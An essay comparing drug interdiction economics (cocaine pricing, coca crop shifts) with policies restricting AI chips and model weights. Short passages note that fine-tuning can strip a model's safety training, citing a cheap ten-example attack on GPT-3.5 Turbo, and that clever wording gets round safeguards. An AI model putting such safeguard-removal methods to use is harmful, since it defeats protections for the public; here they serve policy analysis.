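# What drug interdiction shows about restricting AI model weights and chips

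## Weights, chips and the idea of cutting off supply

Drug interdiction is government action to stop people from making or delivering illegal drugs. Police and soldiers seize shipments, arrest sellers and destroy crops, and regulators control the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs. Governments have done this for decades, and economists have measured whether drugs became more expensive or harder to find, how long the change lasted, and what buyers and sellers turned to instead.

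Governments are now weighing similar measures against artificial intelligence (AI). They are worried about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone do grave harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to build the most advanced AI systems. Some US officials have also reportedly considered forbidding American companies to use Chinese models, according to a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Drug enforcement has long tested whether a state can stop people from getting something they want. Its record applies to AI only to the extent that chips and software behave like drugs, and in some respects they plainly do not.

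### What weights are and what their holder can do

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that applies them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the developer runs examples through the model, and software gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. For a language model, these examples can total trillions of word fragments.

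Those adjustments take an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on thousands of specialised chips working together. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) puts the price of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at $40,000 and the cost of training a recent openly published model at more than $100 million. Ordinary computers are a poor replacement because they have too little memory and pass data to one another too slowly.

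Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably cost millions of dollars, while anyone could rent the hardware to run a model of that size for less than $20 an hour. The result of the expensive training is stored in a file that is easy to copy.

Many leading developers keep that file private. A customer of such a closed model sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, and the company can refuse the request, record it or close the account. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these models are only partly open, because developers usually withhold the training data and much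 of the code. Someone who downloads the model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what a person who holds a model's weights can do that a customer cannot. The holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and can use this to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The holder can also run it on a private machine, where the developer sees nothing. The developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator whom a court could order to stop.

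The contrast with closed models is smaller than it sounds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and at a cost of less than twenty cents. Customers can also get around a closed model's safeguards with clever wording. But the developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice, repair the weakness and cut the customer off, and it loses that chance for good once someone else has the weights.

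### Four targets

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach can target chips, closed weights that someone might steal, weights that have already leaked, or open releases. People debating "controlling AI" often fail to distinguish these, although a measure that works on one may be useless on another.

Chips are the most drug-like of the four because they are physical goods that someone has to carry across a border. They are also easier to monitor than drugs. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) gives the usual argument, from Sastry and colleagues, that officials can detect large clusters of chips, count them and deny them to a buyer, and that very few firms make them. But Kembery argues that this advantage may not last. He cites a forecast that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability will fall about a thousandfold in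 five years. If that is right, limiting chips only delays a particular capability, and the delay ends as the number of chips needed for it shrinks.

Closed weights are stored on a small number of guarded servers. The state can require the developer to guard them better, punish theft, or forbid their export. A LessWrong essay, also called *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a US rule of January 2025 that took the last approach. The rule covered advanced chips and certain closed weights but exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule that May.

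Once weights have leaked, meaning they have left the developer's control without its consent, it is too late to guard them. The authorities can only pursue copies, pressure the websites that host them and prosecute people who keep them.

An open release puts the state in much the same position from the day of publication, and enforcement is harder still because people downloaded the model lawfully. Any control on open releases therefore has to apply to the developer before release. Plan A, a proposal for a joint US-Chinese regime that Alexander defends, would do this by stopping companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. It would not try to track down old ones.

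### How interdiction should work, and the main objection

In theory, interdiction reduces drug use in three steps. First, enforcement makes supply more expensive. Traffickers must replace lost loads, longer routes cost more, and everyone involved wants extra pay, which economists call risk compensation, for the risk of prison, seizure or violence. Second, sellers pass these costs on to buyers. Third, the higher price leads people to use less or never start. How much less depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by one percent.

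On this account, interdiction is like a tax, and it can succeed even while the drug stays on sale. It can also fail at any step. Seized goods may be so cheap to replace that costs hardly rise, or buyers may pay the higher price and keep buying.

Some analysts of chip controls already reason this way. *From Reaction to Strategy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that limits on chip exports can at best make chips more expensive for China in the short run, and compares pursuing smuggling networks to whack-a-mole. In *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, the economist Tom Hwang (2026) explains that the networks come back because smugglers earn more as the price gap across a barrier widens. Enforcement that raises the price therefore also makes smuggling more profitable.

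The main objection to interdiction is that pressure in one place moves production, routes or sellers to another. This is usually called displacement, or the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed at one end bulges at the other. Substitution is different because users or producers stay where they are and switch to another product or input.

Work on AI policy describes both effects. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek, short of chips, substituted more efficient methods and made competitive models. Gomes predicts displacement, with users who lose access to open models moving to informal channels and foreign providers that no auditor can inspect. He limits the prediction to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative, and expects less displacement where governments subsidise monitored access.

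A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar case about a ban that shut foreigners out of leading American models. It argues that foreign customers will look elsewhere and that the nearest alternatives are Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think, which both build on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. These projects show that a substitute is available, but not how many customers would switch because of a ban.

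The displacement objection is easy to overstate in either field. Moving costs money, and a smuggler forced off the best route has to use a worse one. Displacement can therefore still leave supply smaller or more expensive than before, so the amount of displacement matters more than whether it happens.

### The price of a capability

Drug researchers have an obvious measure, the price of a gram. Model weights often have no price. Anthropic says open-weight models "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". A comparison with drugs therefore needs a broader measure, and the natural one is the money, time, skill and legal risk it takes to obtain a capability and use it.

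Someone who wants an AI model's help in breaking into a company's network can download one for free, but must buy or rent hardware to run it. Finding a suitable model and setting it up takes time. Removing its safeguards takes some skill, or a search for a copy from which someone else has removed them. If the law forbids possession, the person also risks prosecution. A ban might therefore make using a model harder or riskier without making it more expensive.

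The monetary cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that Gomes reports. The cost halved about every three months, so if a control had doubled it, the price would have returned to its earlier level in about three months. These figures apply to a fixed level of ability. The newest capabilities start out expensive, so a control can have more effect on them.

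The resale market for Claude in China shows why the other parts of the price matter. Anthropic does not sell Claude there, so users turn to resellers known as transfer stations. According to a report in Lawfare, these customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, whereas buyers of illegal drugs normally pay far more than a legal product would cost. The resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk and divide one subscription among several users. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations, and some secretly supply a weaker model than the one the customer paid for. Supplying a weaker model resembles diluting heroin, which drug economists normally account for with the purity-adjusted price, or price per pure gram, which treats dilution as a price rise. Nobody seems to have calculated an equivalent for AI.

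### Questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a coca field and to a shipment of chips.

1. Which stage of supply did the authorities hit? Drugs pass from farm or laboratory to smuggler to street seller. An AI capability passes from chip factory to training run to weights to a running copy.
2. What happened to price or availability? Seizures and arrests measure the effort of the police, and they can rise while the drug gets cheaper.
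3. How long did the change last? A supply shock, meaning a sudden fall in supply that raises prices, lowers purity or leaves buyers unable to find the product, may pass in weeks or persist for years.
4. What replaced the lost supply? The answer may be another region, another route, another product or nothing.
5. Did harm fall? Fewer deaths or fewer attacks are the purpose of the policy, and a shortage can make matters worse if users move to something more dangerous.

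### Who has compared AI controls with the drug war

Few people have compared restrictions on AI weights and chips to drug interdiction, and hardly any at length. Writers on AI policy usually use other precedents. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons along eight dimensions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report, suggested that controls on AI might come to resemble past controls on cryptography, because AI and cryptography are both immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also points to encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, and notes that the United States banned neither outright. Hwang uses the American prohibition of alcohol.

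The literature mostly mentions drugs in passing. *Artificial Influence* gives them half a sentence, but includes the most important difference, which is that a thief can make unlimited copies of stolen model weights but not of stolen drugs. *Inference Is Adderall for Computers*, an undated personal essay, likens the AI supply chain to that of regulated medicines.

The fullest version of the argument is a comment in an online forum on AI risk. The commenter wrote that people see nuclear non-proliferation as a partly successful prohibition, but that restrictions on AI might turn out more like the drug war. A state can easily find the leading AI companies with their many chips, just as it can regulate large drug manufacturers, but it would struggle to find small groups around the world who improve open-weight models already in circulation. Citing Michael Pollan's book *The Botany of Desire*,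 the commenter added that prohibition pushed cannabis growers towards stronger plants, because smugglers want the most effect per unit of weight, and that a shortage of chips would likewise push developers to get more out of each one.

The argument about small groups is persuasive because it depends on who is visible to the authorities, a practical matter in both fields. The argument about potency is weaker. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, but most of the years it covers came before the chip controls of 2022. Developers were already making models more efficient, and the comment offers no data on how much a shortage would speed this up.

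Two other writers find the comparison reassuring. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) accepts that a ban on dangerous open models would drive them underground. He considers this a benefit, because ordinary companies and users would then avoid them as they avoid illicit drug dealing. His argument covers people who have something to lose, but it hardly addresses determined attackers. Alexander separates two kinds of drug law. The ban on cocaine led to police raids and cartels, while the licensing of Xanax, a sedative, led mainly to paperwork and occasional shortages. He thinks chip rules would resemble the licensing of Xanax, because there are few chip factories and large companies own them. That analogy fits a system in which every serious buyer can get a licence, but export controls that deny chips to a rich and willing customer are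 closer to the ban on cocaine.

None of these works uses measured prices from drug markets or examines how long any particular crackdown lasted. Applying those measurements to weights and chips therefore requires inference, and there is almost no published work to check it against.

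## Enforcement against cocaine and heroin sellers in the United States

Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, while the price of cocaine fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Heroin also became much cheaper. Prices fell even though the greater risk should have raised them if enforcement works like a tax on sellers.

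If a drug market grows, more sellers can go to prison even though each one faces the same risk as before. But the American market was not growing for most of this period. The estimated numbers of chronic cocaine and heroin users each fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000. Those estimates rest on weak data, and analysts have revised them heavily, but they agree that neither market expanded. Meanwhile, *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) puts the number of inmates whose most serious crime was a drug offence at about 24,000 in 1980 and nearly 400,000 in 2000.

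Estimates differ on how far prices fell and when. Using government price records, Werb, Kerr and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the impact of drug law enforcement on illegal drug supply* that US prices, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell 80 percent for cocaine and 81 percent for heroin between 1990 and 2007. Caulkins and Reuter place most of cocaine's decline in the 1980s, with little change in the 1990s and a further drop of about 25 percent from 2000 to 2007. The starting year may explain part of the gap, because a brief shortage made cocaine unusually expensive in 1990. It cannot explain all of it, since the average price that year was only 24 percent higher than in 1989.

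Nobody disputes that prices fell, though. Cocaine also became cheaper in Europe, where its price dropped by about half between 1990 and 2009 according to Werb and colleagues, although no European country punishes dealers as harshly as the United States does. Some of the causes therefore probably lay outside American law enforcement.

### Risks and prices

"Risks and Prices", a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, set out the theory that made these numbers a puzzle. The theory starts from the premise that drug dealers are in business to make money, so they raise their prices to cover what enforcement costs them, and competition keeps them from charging much more than that.

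Seizures are the simplest cost. If police consistently seize a third of all shipments, traffickers will send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, because they expect to lose half a kilogram. Users pay for the lost half kilogram too, but only what it cost to replace, which is very little near the source. A gram of cocaine that sells for more than $100 in Chicago leaves Colombia at about $1, so losing half a gram there for every gram sold adds about fifty cents to the price of each gram.

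Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar work in safer places, and Reuter and Kleiman used the same reasoning to explain why drug sellers are paid for taking risks. In an invented example from Caulkins and Reuter, dealers face an even chance of a prison term that they would accept only for $500,000, so each wants an extra $250,000 to stay in the business. Half of them keep the money and never go to prison, while the other half serve a sentence for which $250,000 is too little compensation. *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) therefore describes enforcement as a "stochastic tax", a tax that falls on sellers at random.

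Illegality also forces dealers to work inefficiently. Simple machines could dilute and package drugs for a fraction of the cost, but dealers do it by hand because the police can easily find and seize a workshop full of machinery. Dealers also keep little stock at the point of sale and have to watch for police and robbers. A courier company will carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas moving a kilogram of cocaine the same distance raised its price by about $13,500.

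Caulkins and Reuter reprint their earlier estimate of what made up the retail cost of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of total cost (percent) |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1 |
| Importing | 12 |
| Retail labour | 13 |
| Higher-level labour | about 3 |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8 to 11 |
| Money laundering | 2 to 4 |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2 |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24 |
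| Compensation for physical risk | 33 |

More than half of what a user paid compensated people for the risk of prison, injury or death. The true share is even higher, because the cost of importing is almost entirely payment for risk. Growing and refining the drug cost almost nothing.

The largest figure in the table, 33 percent for physical risk, is also one of the least certain. It comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak and had attracted many young men prone to violence. Violent crime has since fallen, and the people who buy and sell cocaine are older. If dealers now face less danger from one another, they should accept lower pay, which may explain some of the long fall in prices. Caulkins and Reuter suggest this only as a possibility, because there is hardly any data on it.

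If compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of sellers' costs, as in 1990, and rose in proportion to that risk, a fivefold increase in the risk should have raised the price by 96 percent. Instead, the price fell by three quarters. Either sellers' other costs fell sharply, or sellers did not respond to the risk of prison as the simple theory assumes.

There are reasons to doubt that dealers respond this way. A lawful business that sets its prices too low loses money and closes. David Boyum, whom Caulkins and Reuter cite, pointed out that a drug-dealing business almost never shows a loss on paper. The risks of prison and violence outweigh its expenses but do not appear in any accounts. Dealers may therefore take years to notice that their profits no longer justify the risks. Many also overrate their chances or give little weight to a future prison sentence. Prison can keep people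 in the trade, since a criminal record leaves a released dealer few other ways to earn a living.

The theory does better at explaining where along the supply chain the price rises. Caulkins and Reuter report that a pure kilogram of cocaine cost about $2,400 on leaving Colombia, $19,000 in Los Angeles, $27,000 when sold by the ounce, and $122,000 at retail. Most of the increase came at the bottom of the chain, where individual sellers earn least. Caulkins and Reuter explain that street dealers add more to the price because they spread the pay they want for their risk over far fewer grams than smugglers do. In another invented example, a smuggler who wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms has to add $10 to each gram, while a street dealer who wants only $50,000 but sells half a kilogram a year has to add $100.

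### From the border to the street

Much of interdiction takes place at or before the border, so its value depends on how much a higher import price raises the street price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram when it enters the country and $500,000 a kilogram when sold in small doses in Chicago. Better interdiction then raises the import price by half, to $75,000.

In the additive model, imported heroin is like any other raw material. A wholesaler who pays $25,000 more per kilogram charges the next buyer $25,000 more, and so on down the chain. The user pays an extra $25 for a gram that used to cost $500, a rise of 5 percent. The true figure is slightly higher, because dealers must buy slightly more than they sell to cover thefts and seizures.

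In the multiplicative model, dealers' costs rise with the value of the drugs. Employees and rivals are more tempted to steal a more valuable package, for example, so the people who handle it want more pay or more protection. A 50 percent price increase at the border therefore raises the price by 50 percent at every later stage, and the retail price goes from $500,000 to $750,000.

Whether interdiction is worth its cost depends largely on which of these models is right. Most studies have assumed that costs are additive and concluded that interdiction can do little. In 1988 Reuter and two colleagues projected on this basis that doubling the import price of cocaine or marijuana would raise the retail price by only 10 to 20 percent.

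Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s looked multiplicative because kilogram and retail prices moved by similar percentages, and several later studies reached the same conclusion. But except during short shortages, both prices were falling throughout this period, and one cause could have pushed both down. The cocaine industry was growing abroad and the crack market was growing in the United States, and larger volumes may have made both smuggling and street sales cheaper. In that case, the fall in kilogram prices did not cause the fall in retail prices.

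Evidence from earlier in the supply chain suggests the opposite. The prices of coca leaf in Peru and opium in Afghanistan have fluctuated sharply with little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles or heroin in London. Cocaine prices in the United States also follow American heroin prices more closely than they follow European cocaine prices. That would be surprising if events in the producing countries set retail prices, since cocaine and heroin come from different plants and mostly different places.

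Caulkins and Reuter call this "an open question". They suggest that sellers may pass on cost increases dollar for dollar in the wholesale trade, where the drug is still fairly cheap, and as a percentage of the price near the street, where it is expensive. Data on heroin prices in the Eastern Hemisphere fit such a mixture. In the heroin example, the retail price would then rise by between 5 and 50 percent, a range too wide to settle whether more interdiction is worth paying for.

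Nobody knows whether spending more on interdiction would raise the import price in the first place. Traffickers already take expensive precautions because someone is looking for them, and they might take the same precautions if the government halved the interdiction budget.

The price of AI chips should make interdiction more effective against them than against cocaine, although this is an inference and not a measured result. Cocaine seized near its source was cheap to make, but a smuggler who loses an H100 has to replace a $40,000 chip. Chips also make up much of the cost of training a model. If they were half of a developer's budget, a 50 percent rise in their price would raise the total by 25 percent, even if each extra dollar spent on chips added only a dollar to the total. By contrast, seizing a copy of a model's weights would cost the copy's owner almost nothing.

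### What the extra punishment achieved

Prohibition clearly makes drugs expensive, but toughening an existing prohibition shows little further effect on prices, according to a 2014 research review by Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter. Aziani, who surveyed four decades of Reuter's work, similarly concludes that lighter enforcement can secure many of the benefits of prohibition, while aggressive enforcement often adds to the harm without reducing drug abuse by much. These conclusions are not independent, since Reuter had a hand in nearly all of this work. But he also helped to invent the theory that tougher enforcement should raise prices, and had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

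Both halves of that conclusion can be true because many of the handicaps of illegality begin as soon as the police enforce the law at all. A dealer cannot advertise, sue a supplier or run a packaging plant. Doubling prison sentences does not double these handicaps. Caulkins and Reuter think that about as much enforcement as the United States had in 1980 was enough to impose them. They propose cutting the number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 and expect only modest effects on price and use.

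By analogy, a ban on an AI model might have most of its effect at the start, when law-abiding companies stop hosting and using it. Prosecuting individual downloaders afterwards might add little, though no study has tested either claim.

Werb and colleagues go further than Pollack and Reuter, concluding from the long fall in prices that efforts to control the drug market through law enforcement "are failing". Falling prices alone cannot show that, because prices might have fallen even more without the arrests. More efficient smuggling could have lowered prices by more than tougher punishment raised them.

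Kuziemko and Levitt tried to separate the two by comparing American states. They used a database in which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) records the price, quantity and purity of drugs its undercover agents bought, including more than 2,000 cocaine purchases in a typical year. From these purchases they calculated a cocaine price for each state and year, adjusting for the size and purity of each purchase and excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices. They also ran the analysis on an existing price index for 31 large cities.

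They then estimated how this price varied with two measures of punishment. The number of drug arrests per resident stood for how likely a dealer was to get caught. The share of drug arrests that led to prison stood for how severe the punishment was. Their equation also includes unemployment, income and some other features of each state. In simplified form it reads:

price = b × arrests per resident + c × prison terms per arrest + other features + state effect + year effect

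The state effect controls for anything that makes cocaine permanently more expensive in one state than in another, and the year effect controls for changes that affect the whole country, such as cheaper smuggling. The estimate therefore measures whether cocaine prices rose, relative to the national trend, in states that increased their punishments.

An additional 280 drug arrests per 100,000 residents a year was associated with a price 12 to 22 percent higher. The share of arrests that led to prison made no statistically significant difference to the price in any version of the analysis. Kuziemko and Levitt applied these results to the actual increase in punishment between 1985 and 1996, and estimated that it had raised the price of cocaine by 5 to 15 percent. The introduction to the same article gives 12 to 14 percent, and their working paper, Kuziemko and Levitt (2001), *An Empirical Analysis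 of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, gave 10 to 15 percent.

The comparison between states is the study's best feature, but some problems remain. Arrests per resident depend on how many people sell drugs as well as on how hard the police look for them. If demand for cocaine surges in one state, both the price and the number of arrests may rise, although neither caused the other. The opposite bias arises if the police make more arrests because cocaine has become cheap. The price data are also noisy. Undercover agents do not buy a random sample of drugs, and when Kuziemko and Levitt left the extreme prices in, the results made no sense.

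Even if the estimate is right, the effect is small. If a gram of cocaine cost $115 in 1996, it would have cost between $100 and $110 without eleven years of rising punishment. This contradicts the view that tougher punishment achieved nothing, but it leaves Pollack and Reuter's practical conclusion mostly intact. The study also ties the higher price to arrests, whereas the United States paid for a huge expansion of its prisons.

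Whether the higher price helped depends on how buyers responded, and estimates of the elasticity of demand for hard drugs range from -0.2 to -1.8. With an elasticity of -1, the 5 to 15 percent price increase would have cut cocaine use by about the same percentage. But if the elasticity is -0.5, a 10 percent price increase cuts use by only 5 percent, and users spend about 4.5 percent more on cocaine. Fewer users may overdose, but dealers take in more money and some users steal more to pay for the drug.

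Kuziemko and Levitt doubt that the extra imprisonment was worth its cost, which they estimate at $12 billion a year. On their most generous assumption, it prevented the use of 45 tonnes of cocaine, so each gram would have had to do about $270 of harm to people other than its users to justify the expense. They cite an estimate that implies total harm of only about $50 a gram, including harm to users. However, they credit the policy with reducing violent and property crime by 1 to 3 percent, since many drug dealers also commit other crimes. The reduction would have been larger if prisons had had more room, because roughly one other prisoner was released early for every two additional drug offenders imprisoned.

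### Cocaine prices since 2025

Recent news reports fit the older pattern, although they contain few firm numbers. According to AlterNet's *'Cocaine has never been more affordable' — thanks to Trump*, an undated summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, pure cocaine cost $60 to $75 a gram in the United States, about 25 percent less than before. Caulkins and Reuter gave a retail price of $122 a gram. If both figures refer to the same kind of sale, the price has fallen by 40 to 50 percent even before adjusting for inflation.

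That report's explanation is that the government moved officers from cocaine to fentanyl and immigration, which left gaps at the border for the Jalisco New Generation Cartel to use. A surge of cheaper Colombian cocaine followed. On this account, less enforcement made cocaine cheaper, as the risks and prices theory predicts.

The Trump administration has also used the armed forces to attack boats it suspects of carrying drugs. *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl* (Oyer, 2026) reported that these attacks had killed 215 people by the end of June and that prices remained stable. In October, *Trumps Anti-Drogen-Krieg bewirkt wohl das Gegenteil* (2026), from the German news channel ntv, described cocaine prices as falling in both the United States and Europe. The two reports disagree about the trend, but neither found that cocaine had become more expensive, as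 it should have if the campaign were cutting off supply.

Officials have reached a similar conclusion. The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) draws on a DEA assessment, a closed briefing to Congress, and interviews with current and former officials. It reports that the strikes had not reduced the amount of cocaine entering the country, had led traffickers to develop new tactics, and were undermining traditional investigations.

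The cost breakdown helps to explain why such a violent campaign could have so little effect on price. Importing made up 12 percent of the retail cost in 1990. Even if the strikes doubled that cost, retail prices would rise by only about 12 percent on the additive model, and a large enough increase in supply could offset the rise. The campaign is also recent, and dealers may take a long time to adjust their prices to a new risk, so it is better evidence about the short-term effects of strikes than about their long-term effects.

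### Swamping and tipping points

The risks and prices theory describes a stable market. The American cocaine market of the early 1980s was growing fast, and growth can undo the effect of enforcement, which Kleiman called enforcement swamping. Dealers care about the amount of enforcement per kilogram sold. If the market grows tenfold while the police and courts expand fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half, even though arrests rise.

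Swamping can also spread from one drug to another. The same police, courts and prisons handle cocaine and heroin cases, so a surge in cocaine sales leaves less capacity for heroin cases. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that this may be one reason heroin became cheaper too.

Swamping explains the original puzzle only for the first few years. Cocaine sales may well have grown faster than enforcement between 1981 and 1985, and sellers may have been safer in 1985 than in 1981. After 1985 the risk per seller almost certainly rose. For the rest of the decade, Caulkins and Reuter offer the broader explanation that the trade was still changing. Smugglers were moving their main route from Miami to the southwestern border, and sales were shifting from friends in nightclubs to professional dealers on street corners. These changes plausibly made the business more efficient, but nobody has measured by how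 much.

Swamping also implies that a drug market can settle at two very different sizes. A small market tends to stay small because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, users face more disapproval, and a small police unit can put every dealer at serious risk. Once a drug is widely used, most users know several dealers, so arresting one changes little and the market tends to stay large. If a small market grows past a tipping point between these two sizes, it keeps growing until it becomes a large one.

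In most mathematical models of drug markets, the tipping point comes at a low level of use. Once use reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level, the market has already passed it. A government that waits until a drug is an obvious problem has probably waited too long to keep it rare. It can still slow the growth, which may be worth doing, but making a mass market small again takes an enormous and sustained effort.

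Caulkins and Reuter give several reasons why an arrest should achieve more in a young market. One is that the remaining dealers may be unable to replace the lost supply. People mostly learn high-level smuggling by working with an existing smuggler, which limits how fast the number of smugglers can grow. If the number of users grows at rate *a* and smuggling capacity grows at a slower rate *b*, the number of users per unit of capacity grows in proportion to e^((a−b)t), where *t* is time. For example, if users double every year while capacity grows by half, that ratio triples in just under four years. Arresting a smuggler during those years can leave customers with nothing to buy, whereas in a mature market the other smugglers order more.

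Early users also recruit other users, so preventing one of them from starting can prevent several others from starting later. And people who are only trying a drug are probably more sensitive to its price than people who depend on it.

If AI capabilities spread in a similar way, governments would benefit most from restricting a dangerous capability while only a few developers had it. Part of the reasoning applies to AI, since a handful of developers is easy to watch and people who know how to build such a model can teach others. The part about supply does not apply to published weights, because one release can serve any number of users. Supply need not lag behind demand at any stage, so enforcement might stop being effective on the day the weights are published. All of this is inference from the structure of the two markets.

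The drug evidence for early enforcement is very thin, because researchers collect data on drugs that have become a problem, and a drug that never spread leaves little to measure. Ketamine, LSD, PCP and GHB have all stayed much rarer than cocaine. The police may have kept them rare, or most people may like them less. Caulkins and Reuter admit there is no way to tell.

Their most suggestive case is methamphetamine in Missouri. In 1995 the drug was popular on the West Coast but not in Missouri, where it later became common. Missourians probably did not dislike it more in 1995 than fifteen years later, and a legal product would have spread across the country quickly. Enforcement may therefore have delayed the drug's spread to Missouri by a decade, but no one knows how fast it would have spread without enforcement.

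The sequence of events is clearer for LSD. Supply dried up around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers, as one would expect in a small market with few people at the top. But sellers had also relied on Grateful Dead and Phish concerts to meet their customers. The Grateful Dead's leader, Jerry Garcia, died in 1995, and Phish stopped touring in 2000.

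## Destroying and banning drug crops in Colombia and Afghanistan

A government can also destroy or ban the crops that drugs are made from. Fields stay in one place and are visible from the air, so a farmer is easier to find than a smuggler. But the crop accounts for so little of the retail price that traffickers can easily pay farmers more or buy from someone else. In South America, decades of efforts to suppress coca, the plant used to make cocaine, mostly changed where it grew. In Afghanistan, a Taliban ban cut the area planted with opium poppy by 95 percent in one year.

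### The air bridge from Peru

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia, although Colombians dominated the cocaine trade. *Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) describes how Colombian traffickers bought coca paste (a half-finished form of cocaine), flew it home in small planes and refined it there. The United States tried to cut this route with the Air Bridge Denial Program, which ran from the late 1980s to 2001. American radar stations and surveillance aircraft found suspicious planes, and the Peruvian air force forced them to land or shot them down. American planners expected coca prices in Peru to collapse for lack of buyers, farmers to give up the crop, and Colombian laboratories to run short of paste.

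Prices did collapse when the programme expanded in 1995. Between January and September of that year, a kilogram of coca leaf in Peru's main growing valley fell from $3 to $0.40, and a kilogram of paste from $850 to $100. Pilots had charged about $30,000 to fly a load across the border in 1994, and by 1997 they wanted about $180,000. Peruvian farmers abandoned coca, but Colombian farmers planted it. Friesendorf gives US government estimates of the area in hectares:

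| Year | Peru | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

Peru lost about 81,000 hectares of coca and Colombia gained about 85,000. Friesendorf thinks the balloon effect is a misleading metaphor for these changes, even though the figures seem to fit it well, because several other things were happening at the same time. Coca was already spreading in Colombia before 1995. A fungus had destroyed an estimated 30 percent of the coca in Peru's main valley. Colombian police arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel in 1995, and smaller groups took over. Many of them could not afford flights to Peru, so they got Colombian peasants to plant coca. Guerrillas who taxed the coca fields were also gaining ground in the Colombian countryside.

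A fungus makes coca scarcer, which should have raised the price of Peruvian leaf, so the price collapse must have come from a loss of buyers. Friesendorf concludes that air interdiction was an important cause of the move and that coca would have shifted more slowly without it. But the Cali arrests also removed buyers that year, so prices cannot show how much each contributed.

The pilots' higher fees gave traffickers a reason to buy coca closer to home, but they were far too small to affect the retail price of cocaine in the United States. In the late 1980s a plane typically carried between 800 and 2,500 pounds of paste. Spread over a load that size, an extra $150,000 comes to between $130 and $410 a kilogram, while a kilogram of cocaine sold for more than $100,000 on American streets. That may be why US cocaine prices, purity and consumption were all fairly stable in the late 1990s.

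The programme ended in April 2001, after the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying American missionaries and killed a woman and her baby.

### Plan Colombia

By then Colombia grew more coca than any other country, and the United States had moved its main effort there. Under Plan Colombia, which began in 2000, the United States helped fund Colombian operations against coca growers, traffickers and guerrillas. Planes sprayed coca with the herbicide glyphosate, and workers pulled up bushes by hand. *Diffusion of crime control benefits* (Dávalos and Morales, 2022) cites a figure of more than $10 billion for US counter-drug spending in Colombia since 1999.

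Spraying appeared to reduce Colombia's coca area much more than its potential cocaine output. According to UN estimates, which are higher than the American ones for 2000, the area fell from about 163,000 hectares in 2000 to 78,000 in 2006. Potential output fell by only about a tenth, because each remaining hectare produced nearly twice as much. Growers had switched to more productive bushes, planted them more densely and learned to extract more cocaine from the leaf.

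Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo explain this response in *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking* (2016). Their model has two contests. In the first, the state and the growers fight over land, and producers combine the land they keep with labour, chemicals and equipment to make cocaine. In the second, the state and the traffickers fight over smuggling routes, and traffickers use the routes they keep to move the cocaine they buy. The United States pays part of the Colombian state's costs in both contests, and everyone decides how much to spend based on what the others do.

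A simplified formula shows why taking land achieves so little:

cocaine output = (land)^s × (other inputs)^(1−s)

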